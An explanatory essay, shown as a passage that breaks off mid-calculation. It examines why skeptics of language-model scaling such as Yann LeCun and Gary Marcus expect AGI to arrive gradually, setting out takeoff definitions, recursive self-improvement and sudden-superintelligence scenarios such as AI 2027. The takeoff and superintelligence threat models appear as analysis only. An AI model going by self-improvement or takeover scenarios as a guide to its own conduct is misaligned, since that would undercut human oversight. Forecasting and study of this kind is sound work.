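# Why Most Skeptics of Language-Model Scaling Expect Gradual Rather Than Sudden AGI

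## What scaling skeptics doubt, and what gradual and sudden arrival mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The best-funded attempt to reach it uses large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. They have improved these models mainly by scaling, which means adding computing power, data and further training within the same general method. A scaling skeptic doubts that this will ever produce AGI, even with modest refinements. Skeptics think the method lacks something AGI requires, and that until someone finds it, larger models will improve without reaching AGI.

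That view leaves open how AGI would arrive once somebody finds the missing idea. The idea might come in pieces over many years, with each piece going into products that people use and learn from. Or it might work very well very soon, because so much computing power is already available to run it. A person can think that language models will never become AGI and also think that whatever replaces them will surpass human ability within months. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and most of the other well-known doubters expect a gradual arrival, but the neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes does not. Doubt about language models may support the expectation of gradual arrival, or the same people may just tend to hold both opinions.

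### What the doubt is about

As developers add computing power, a language model's error at predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate about scaling between an invented believer and an invented skeptic. The believer's strongest evidence is that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The skeptic accepts the curve but argues that models already beat people at predicting the next word, so further improvement need not make them more general. He also expects data to run short, since on his rough extrapolation a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than anyone has. The believer hopes that models will generate their own training data. Patel himself put the chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware,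 would reach AGI by 2040 at 70 percent and gave the skeptic's side 30 percent.

Skeptics can doubt scaling and still expect language models to improve. Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 column, described LeCun and Marcus, who seldom agree, as making much the same case. Both argued that false statements and weak logical reasoning were not disappearing as models grew, and that returns to scale would diminish. Neither argument requires that models stop improving. The columnist objected instead to confident claims that a language model will never do some particular task. Experts used to say this about programming, which by 2024 was among the models' strongest skills. A skeptic can be wrong about every such task and still be right about AGI, though each mistake is a reason to trust the skeptic's judgment of the models' limits a little less.

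Skeptics have lost a lot of ground lately. As of December 2026, AI can do mathematics that had defeated the best human mathematicians for generations. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that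 was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether this is the beginning of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people in nearly every domain. The 2024 complaint about logical reasoning now looks badly dated. A skeptic can still point out that a professional mathematician was working with the machine, and that a machine writing a formal proof can check exactly when it has succeeded, while much intellectual work has no such test.

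The doubt is also somewhat vague, because "modest refinements" has no agreed boundary. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the network design that language models use) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He treats the list as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with a current chatbot. LeCun, as Alexander reads him, would go back to just before the transformer and keep deep learning. Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else. Two people can therefore agree that AGI needs a new paradigm (a new basic way of building AI) but disagree by decades of research about how much of the old one must be replaced.

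### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about the future of AI often slide between these:

1. **Is scaling enough?** Will larger language models, modestly refined, become AGI?
2. **When does AGI come?** The usual word for the answer is a timeline.
3. **How fast does ability rise near the end?** Once AI is clearly on the way to AGI, how long until it far exceeds people?
4. **How fast does society change afterwards?** How quickly do firms, professions and governments alter what they do?

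The most common leap is from "scaling is not enough" to "AGI is far away." Patel made it in 2023, arguing that if scaling failed, the path to AGI would be much longer, because a better architecture would have to improve learning efficiency by more than two decades of research had. Alexander thinks the inference fails. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. In one common form, the chance of waiting longer than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally important idea within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to sixteen years ago, it gives even odds within sixteen years and a one-in-four chance within about five.

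This estimate is crude. It relies on a single number and allows for only one missing idea, so a skeptic who thinks several are missing, each depending on the one before, would have to repeat the calculation for each. Still, it is enough to support Alexander's point that a quarter chance within three to five years is hard to reconcile with treating AGI as a problem for a later generation. A skeptic who argues for a long timeline needs a reason beyond the failure of scaling.

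AI's abilities and society can also change at different speeds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect society to change slowly whatever the technology can do. So some critics may use "gradual" to describe how AI improves, while others may use it to describe how institutions such as hospitals and courts change.

### Takeoff, and two ways to measure it

Takeoff is the period between the first AI clearly relevant to AGI and AI far beyond human ability. AGI arrives gradually if takeoff lasts many years and people visibly use weaker versions along the way. It arrives suddenly if takeoff lasts from days to about two years and the weaker versions give little useful warning. Some cases, such as a four-year takeoff, fit neither definition clearly.

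Other writers define the speeds differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI and called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted a definition that an economist could check. He counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes this definition.

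"Slow" is relative here. An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff includes a doubling in four years, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year, followed by even faster growth. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one in the thousand years after 4000 BC and probably another in the preceding six thousand years, when farming began, though the records for the earlier period are very thin. Estimates of output from so long ago support little more than the conclusion that a sudden takeoff, by this measure, would be rare but not unprecedented.

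A more practical weakness of the test is that it measures output, which can trail ability. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part begins at 1 percent of an economy of size 100 and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3 percent. Total output at the end of each of the next four years is then 106, 121, 172 and 367. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, and no earlier four-year period contains a doubling, so Christiano's test counts the takeoff as fast. Yet the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, while someone watching only total output would have seen little growth at first and then a sudden jump.

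Bostrom's own tool is about ability directly. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the chapter, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Intelligence has no good unit, so we use an invented scale on which a human-level system scores 100 and a score of 200 counts as superintelligent. We measure effort in researcher-years of work per calendar year.

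| Effort per year | Difficulty (researcher-years per point) | Points gained per year | Time from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | about 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 years |

Ten times the effort speeds up progress as much as a tenth of the difficulty does, and together they shorten a decade's work to five weeks. In the last row, which is the case gradualists tend to have in mind, effort rises tenfold but the remaining problems get ten times harder, so the pace stays the same.

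Effort might rise that much because the AI starts doing the work. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. After crossover, smarter systems do more research, which makes them smarter, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The reading guide uses Google's search engine to show how far an ordinary useful tool is from crossover. If Google made the search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spent half a percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its labor, so the tool would contribute only a little to its own improvement.

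Even a strong self-improvement loop need not make AGI arrive suddenly. In the first row of the table, the climb from 100 to 200 takes ten years. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while difficulty stays fixed, growth becomes exponential at 10 percent a year, and the climb takes about seven years. If difficulty also grows in proportion, the climb takes ten years again. Whether self-improvement leads to a sudden arrival therefore depends on how strong the loop is and how difficulty changes, not just on whether a loop exists. Extra effort also doesn't always speed up progress. The guide compared funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with measures of technical progress and found surprisingly little relation between them.

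Falling difficulty matters more for a scaling skeptic. Bostrom thought that AI could turn out to be very easy to improve if a single last key insight came when much else was ready. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes the sudden case in almost the same way, with one insight turning "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence" and AI going from well below human level to human level or beyond with nothing in between. Some skeptics similarly say that today's language models only match patterns and that real intelligence needs an idea nobody has had. If they are right, a sudden arrival is at least easy to imagine.

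It may still be unlikely that the last insight comes after everything else is in place. One participant in the reading group objected that this is conceivable but seems rare at large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any technology. On the second point, skeptics say that AI is missing its central idea, which they don't say about every technology.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting, used a more concrete measure than either of these. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming that AGI comes by 2100, he gave a 25 percent chance that this would take less than one year, a 50 percent chance of less than three years and an 80 percent chance of less than ten, but warned that the numbers were not robust. His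 median of three years is slightly above the two-year cutoff for a sudden arrival, with substantial probability on each side of the cutoff.

### Timeline against takeoff

Timelines can be short or long and takeoff can be gradual or sudden, which gives four combinations, each held by someone. OpenAI best fits the combination of a short timeline and a gradual takeoff. Its 2023 document *Planning for AGI and beyond* called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence," and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that the company had come to see AGI as the result of steady improvement, with no single dramatic moment. The fit is imperfect because the 2023 document also expected the final stages to go quickly. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a short timeline and a sudden takeoff, with AI going from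 superhuman programming to superintelligence within months, during 2027.

The economist Robin Hanson expects a long wait and a gradual arrival. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson compared the AI revolution to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of sudden takeoff. Byrnes expects a long wait and a sudden arrival. His *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) estimates perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive signs of a new paradigm and superintelligence. His wait is long only in a relative sense, because it depends on a discovery that could come early.

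| | Gradual arrival | Sudden arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | OpenAI | *AI 2027* |
| **Long timeline** | Robin Hanson | Steven Byrnes |

Doubt about scaling is a reason to expect AGI later, though Alexander's arithmetic suggests it is a weaker reason than it looks. It is not obviously a reason to expect AGI to arrive gradually. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces a passage in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the same grid and calls short timelines with slow takeoff the safest quadrant. Part of his reasoning was that if AGI came early, there would be less of an overhang, a stock of computing power already built that a better idea could put to use. If he is right about that, a long wait makes a sudden arrival more likely, and the skeptics' usual combination of long timelines and gradual arrival needs explaining.

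## Yann LeCun: several missing parts, found in the open

Yann LeCun is probably the most prominent scaling skeptic. He helped invent deep learning, the technology behind language models, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. After about twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is trying to build an alternative to language models.

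LeCun expects machines to match people in every domain eventually. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika in the journal *Dædalus*, he rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. If it were general, he said, a $30 gadget couldn't beat you at chess. He talks instead about human-level AI, which is close to what AGI means here, and about "advanced machine intelligence," which includes the intelligence of animals.

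### What he thinks language models lack

LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong material. In a 2024 interview, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared a model's training text with what a small child sees. The text came to about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at roughly two bytes each:

10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

Someone reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

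16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

The child has taken in nearly 60 times as much data, and hardly any of it is language. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by watching and handling things. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he made the same comparison at a Paris conference in July 2026.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun agreed but thought this made text worse for training, because a system that learns by prediction finds structure in whatever repeats, and compressed data repeats less. Children born blind are harder for him to explain, since they receive far less data than sighted children and still learn to reason, plan and find their way around. Other companies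 can also train their models on video.

He also says that language models have no proper world model. By this he means a system that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts what the world will be like afterwards:

next state = *f*(current state, action)

The state can leave out everything that doesn't matter to the decision. A machine with a good world model can predict what its actions will do before it performs them. Given the goal of moving a bottle to the left side of a table, it predicts where the bottle would end up after each of several sequences of pushes, then carries out the best one. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using equations they wrote themselves. LeCun wants machines to learn the equivalent of those equations by observation.

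Comparing imagined sequences is a kind of search, and LeCun says a pure language model does no search because it just produces one token after another. In his conversation with Manyika, he acknowledged that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. He called this a very primitive form of search and said such systems were no longer pure language models.

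LeCun's objection now depends heavily on the word "pure." In 2024 he said that language models couldn't really reason and certainly couldn't plan. That is very hard to say of a model like Claude, which Levent Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun can reply that these are no longer pure language models, and he did tell Manyika that programs and proofs are easier to train on because a machine can check them. But if developers can add search to a language model, the lack of search in pure ones is now little reason to think developers will fall short of AGI. LeCun's remaining objection is that a machine should search in some abstract space rather than in words, much as a person imagines rotating a water bottle without describing it.

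### Predicting an abstraction

LeCun and his colleagues spent about ten years trying to teach machines how the world works by training them to predict video, and for most of that time it didn't work. A language model handles uncertainty about the next word by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible frame of a video. As a camera pans around a room, a system might predict that a wall is coming, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet.

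LeCun illustrates the difficulty with a car driving past trees on a windy day. Suppose leaves fill 95 percent of the picture and move unpredictably. A system trained to predict every pixel would be rewarded mostly for guessing about leaves, and even if it learned everything about traffic, it would reduce its error on only the other 5 percent.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training works like this:

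1. Take an image or video, *x*, and make a damaged copy, *x′*, for instance by hiding part of it.
2. Pass both through an encoder, a network that turns each into a list of numbers called a representation.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to work out the representation of *x* from the representation of *x′*.

The difference from a system that fills in missing pixels lies in what counts as an error:

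pixel prediction: error = distance between *x* and the reconstructed *x*

JEPA: error = distance between Enc(*x*) and Pred(Enc(*x′*))

Because JEPA measures its error between representations, the encoder can drop whatever it can't predict. For example, it can record that leaves are moving without recording where each one is. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

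Training can fail through what researchers call collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every input. The predictor is then always right but has learned nothing. One remedy is to show the system pairs of different images and push their representations apart. Another is to train only one of the two encoders directly. To turn a JEPA into a world model, developers also give the predictor an action, such as turning a steering wheel by ten degrees, and train it to predict the representation of the next camera image.

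By 2024, LeCun said, a version for video could recognize actions fairly accurately, and early results suggested that it could tell physically possible scenes from impossible ones. But he said nobody knew how to train a machine to plan at several levels. Someone traveling from New York to Paris plans to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from the chair, but never plans the whole trip as muscle movements. In 2026 he still thought human-level AI needed "a few conceptual breakthroughs."

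### Why he says AGI will not be an event

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody is going to discover the secret of AGI, turn on a machine and have AGI. He has given several reasons in that interview and since, and only some depend on his doubts about language models.

An engineer who thinks larger language models will become AGI would reject LeCun's claim that several parts are still missing. She would also see no reason for AI to reach the level of a cat first, since language models write proofs and their abilities have never much resembled a cat's. But she could agree with him that rivals copy breakthroughs quickly and that engineers make machines safe by trial and correction. His claim that no small secret team can succeed depends partly on his doubts about scaling. He says AGI is a scientific problem that will take the whole research community, but if the engineer is right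 and only scaling remains, a company with enough chips could build it in secret.

LeCun's list of parts that must work together includes learning from video, a large lasting memory, reasoning, and planning at several levels. He expected building the whole system to take at least a decade, and probably much longer, because researchers would run into problems that nobody had yet seen. This is a good reason to expect a long wait for AGI, but it supports a gradual arrival only if the parts are useful before the system is complete.

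Suppose AGI needs four parts and a complete system scores 100. If each part adds 25 points, the score rises through 25, 50 and 75, and everyone can see AGI coming. Now suppose instead that each missing part divides the score by ten. As researchers add the parts, the score goes from 0.01 to 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100, so the last part adds 90 points. LeCun calls the missing abilities essential and says it is a mistake to expect a system to become intelligent without them, which sounds more like the second case. But his best-known invention, the convolutional network for recognizing images, is an example of the first. Carmakers put it into automatic emergency brakes within a few years, long before cars could drive themselves.

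**Others copy breakthroughs within months.** LeCun said that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months without detailed instructions. Just knowing something is possible makes it worth trying, and engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. He concludes that no single AI will get far ahead of the rest.

How far ahead the leader gets depends on how fast AI is improving. If rivals are always three months behind, the leader is about 19 percent more capable when ability doubles every year, and eight times as capable when it doubles every month. So LeCun can't use rapid copying to show that progress will be gradual, because copying keeps rivals close only if progress is already gradual. Copying does make it less likely that one company will control AGI alone, but it doesn't slow the jump and may speed it up, since more builders would be working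 on the same idea with more chips. The next good idea could spread as quickly as deep learning did in speech recognition. LeCun told Manyika that practically every phone's speech recognition was using deep learning within eighteen months of the first papers on using it for speech.

LeCun dismisses the idea that ten people working in secret could reach AGI within a few years. He argues that a problem a group can solve in secret was probably not very hard, and AGI is very hard. But Steven Byrnes thinks a small team could find a compact algorithm that provides most of what AGI requires. Even if LeCun is right about how science works, the community may publish nearly all of the pieces and leave one group to add the last one. AGI could then arrive suddenly even though the research was gradual and public. The transformer paper was public from the start and, by LeCun's count, had about 700 citations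 before its conference presentation, but very few of those early readers can have expected ChatGPT.

**Engineers make machines safe step by step.** Two-engine jets now carry passengers across oceans. LeCun points out that engineers achieved this through decades of refinement, without a general theory of safe turbojets. He expects AI to go the same way, with builders adding guardrails and correcting them when they fail. He also thinks his own designs will be easier to control than language models. In VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he says "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" that people give them. That is reassuring only if the goals are right, and LeCun accepts that guardrails will sometimes be wrong. Correcting them takes time, which engineers have only if AI improves slowly enough and the early failures are survivable. The turbojet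 comparison therefore assumes that AGI arrives gradually, so someone who expects a sudden arrival has no reason to accept it.

### The step from dog to human

LeCun comes closest to describing takeoff itself in his claim about animal-level intelligence. He expects the first machines with all the characteristics of human-level intelligence to be about as smart as a cat or a parrot. Researchers would then gradually make them smarter, adding guardrails as they go.

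But in a December 2025 interview on the Information Bottleneck podcast, LeCun said that reaching dog level was the hardest part, and that a system there would already have most of the ingredients of human intelligence. If so, the long stretch of research comes before dog level, and human level might follow soon after. Other remarks of his support this. In 2024 he told Fridman that orangutans are almost as smart as people. He also said that combining an animal's understanding of the world with language was "going to be a winner."

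Language is the part that already exists. A machine with a dog's grasp of the world could do no office work, so most people might not see it as a step toward AGI. But researchers could connect it to a language model that already does research-level mathematics. The combination might surpass people in many fields almost at once, because it would keep all the language model's abilities. LeCun doesn't say this will happen, and joining the two systems could be difficult; he warns elsewhere that getting the parts to work together is "another story." Still, his account allows the last step to be fast, and the only thing in it that clearly slows that step is the chance of unforeseen problems.

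His estimates of when human-level AI will arrive also leave open whether the last stretch of progress will take ten years or one. In the December 2025 interview, he gave five to ten years as the most optimistic case and said it might take twenty or more. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he called human-level AI "almost certainly much harder than we think."

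Hardware could slow progress more than anything else LeCun mentions. In 2024 he estimated that matching one human brain would take 100,000 to a million GPUs, the chips that run AI, each using between half a kilowatt and a kilowatt, for a total of 50 megawatts to a gigawatt. If he is right, the first company to build human-level AI could run only a few copies of it, too few to quickly take over research from thousands of people. He mentioned this as an aside, but it is a better argument for gradual arrival than several of the ones he stresses. Its weakness is that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude.

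### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026, a large sum for a company without a product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla and has explored uses in manufacturing and biomedicine. In September Michael Rabbat, one of its vice presidents, said that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Withholding those plans conflicts somewhat with LeCun's praise of openness, though he has always allowed companies to keep applications private and asks them to publish the science.

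The published science has been encouraging but not decisive. Tech Times described preprints from LeCun's circle in late May that supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but showed that current models were brittle. On October 29, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study reporting that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, called this only "perhaps" the proof LeCun had been looking for.

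The October result supports LeCun's doubts about scaling language models but counts somewhat against his expectation that AGI will arrive gradually. If a much smaller model can learn more about the world, the replacement for language models may need far less computing power than companies already own, and that surplus would make a sudden arrival easier. But a better picture of the world is a long way from AGI, and a method that works at small scale may stop improving at a larger one.

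### The dishwasher test

LeCun's favorite evidence against language models comes from ordinary physical tasks. A ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. In 2024 he said robotics would make no significant progress until machines had world models they could train for themselves. At Brown in April 2026 he called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world."

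By the autumn, that claim was too strong. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, promoted for its computer skills. Within about a week an OpenAI employee had connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and on its fifth attempt it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra briefly led one robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots. Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions and left the movements to other software, but Astra could specify the gripper's positions itself. However, it had to stop and think for several seconds about each movement, which is far too slow for most jobs.

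The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis then tried something very close to LeCun's own example. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), it gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, and was perfect at playing a toy piano and adding on an abacus. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time.

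Nearly all the models failed to load the dishwasher. In 90 attempts across all of them, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The models had five practice runs, while LeCun says a child learns this kind of task in one. He described much the same limit in 2024, when he said that navigation already worked but clearing a dinner table was far off.

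A similar division appeared in *RoboColiseum*, a simulated contest between four leading general models and software built for robots. The general models won on following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost on complex handling such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one trial a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it without trouble once the testers told it to use the handles. One sentence of advice fixed the problem, so the gap LeCun would call a missing world model may be smaller than he thinks.

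*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) got around the problem by giving Astra a library of ready-made movements to choose from. Using these, a real humanoid robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen, throwing away spoiled milk and later fetching medicine that was out of sight. In 2024 LeCun had accepted a similar division of labor, with a language model making the high-level plans and another system handling the movements. He expected that other system to be a JEPA, but in *HomeBody* it wasn't.

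The gap is also closing quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time in November, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects models to reach the benchmark's maximum score before long.

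LeCun may still be right that language models will stall on the hardest physical tasks. But robotics was the field where he was surest that progress required new ideas, and a general-purpose model improved there so abruptly that one roboticist told Williams it had "kind of shocked people." If roboticists had so little warning, LeCun has not given enough support for his confidence that everyone will see human-level AI coming.

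## Gary Marcus: combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, agrees with LeCun that language models lack a proper model of the world. LeCun wants neural networks to learn what they need by observation, but Marcus wants to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules that a person can read and check. He has argued for this combination, which he calls neurosymbolic AI, since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He often says that AGI is a long way off, but he has said far less about how quickly AI would improve once researchers had the missing components.

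### What he thinks networks get wrong

Marcus's oldest complaint is that neural networks generalize unreliably. They do well on problems like those in their training data but can fail on slightly larger or stranger ones. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) described the technology as essentially a statistical way of classifying patterns from sample data. On this view, a network has no rule to apply when a problem differs from the samples.

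He also complains that language models invent facts. A model produces likely text and has no separate list of facts to check it against. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, from May 2025, Marcus recalled promises made in 2023 that these errors would be gone within months. He repeated the complaint in September 2026 in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026).

A chess program has a stable model of its world because it stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. A language model that plays by predicting text has to work out the position from the list of moves, and sometimes gets it wrong. Marcus cited language models' unreliable chess as part of his case in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

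Some of his older evidence is out of date. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) noted that no AI could pass an eighth-grade science exam or write an essay good enough for a freshman composition class. He doubted that better learning algorithms and more data would bring machines much closer to thinking. Language models came largely from those two improvements, and they now do both tasks easily. He may still be right about reliability, but he underestimated how much a network could learn without built-in rules.

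### Splitting a puzzle between two programs

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short recipe solves it for any number of disks, *n*:

1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same recipe.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
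3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it, using the recipe again.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. A symbolic program that can solve it with three disks can solve it with ten, because the rule is the same. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that language models solved small versions of the puzzle but failed on larger ones.

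A robot that plays with real blocks also has to see them, and it is very hard to write rules for seeing. A hybrid system therefore uses a neural network to turn the camera image into statements such as "the small block is on the left peg," and a symbolic planner to work out the next legal move from those statements.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a test of this idea by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. They compared a hybrid with two vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. The table gives the success rates. The middle column is a rough estimate of the success rate with four blocks if each move were as reliable as it was with three.

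| | Three blocks | Four blocks, expected | Four blocks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Best network | 34% | 10% | 0% |

A longer puzzle gives any robot more chances to make a mistake, so some decline is not evidence of poor generalization. But both networks failed every time on four blocks, which is worse than the extra moves alone would explain. That fits Marcus's diagnosis, although a network with a 10 percent chance of success could easily fail every time in so few attempts. The hybrid also did somewhat worse than expected. The networks used nearly a hundred times as much energy as the hybrid.

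Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts hybrid was purpose-built. He wants a general system that can work out for itself which rules a new situation needs, and nobody has built one. A language model can partly do this by writing the three-step recipe as a computer program and running it. Marcus counts that as neurosymbolic AI, so the leading companies may already be doing what he asked for.

### Whether today's systems are the hybrid he wanted

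Marcus says some current systems already combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (an LLM is a large language model). Its source code had leaked, and he found at its center a 3,167-line program with 486 branch points, made largely of if-then rules. In a post the next month, Marcus (2026) put the total at 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He also counts AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as combining the two, along with any model that uses ordinary code to do part of its work.

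This definition is very broad, since nearly every product with a neural network also has ordinary code around it. One reader commented under the essay that years before Claude Code, OpenAI had used simple text matching to catch unacceptable output from GPT-3. If that makes GPT-3 a hybrid too, being a hybrid can't explain why Claude Code is so much better.

Marcus writes that scaling isn't what made Claude Code better. To show this, someone would have to test an old model in the new program and a new model in an old program, and see which change mattered more. He doesn't cite such a test. He says version 4.6 particularly impressed him, but 4.6 is the version number of the language model, not of the rules around it.

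The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an even harder case for Marcus's view. The symbolic program does the planning in the Tufts robot, but in a computer-checked proof it only confirms that each step follows, while the language model and the mathematician working with it find the argument. The network is doing much of the reasoning, which Marcus wanted to give to something else. He could fairly reply that nobody would trust 17 million lines of proof without the checker.

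*Gary Marcus*, on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, quotes Scott Alexander's report of an earlier exchange in which Marcus gave a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI without a paradigm shift and a 20 percent chance without some form of symbol manipulation. Alexander's own figures were 40 and 66 percent. If calling a code interpreter is enough to count as symbol manipulation, that part of the disagreement is nearly over, and a believer in scaling can accept Marcus's view without changing any plans.

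But Marcus thinks a lot is still missing. The hybrid is the first of four steps he set out in 2020, and the other three concern knowledge, reasoning and world models. According to *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Antithesis' summary of a 2026 interview, the remaining problems include reasoning about time and space and extracting structured descriptions from raw data. He expects solving them to take at least a decade.

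### What he has said about speed

Marcus's fullest written response to a sudden-arrival scenario is his May 2025 essay on *AI 2027*. He complained that the scenario never explains how each AI system produces the next, more powerful one. He also argued that very few major advances go from conception to full use in six months. His example was driverless cars, which enthusiasts in 2012 had promised for 2017 but which, by his count, had reached about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities when he wrote.

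He then multiplied. Suppose the scenario needs eight unlikely things to happen, each with a 5 percent chance and each independent of the others:

0.05^8 ≈ 0.00000000004

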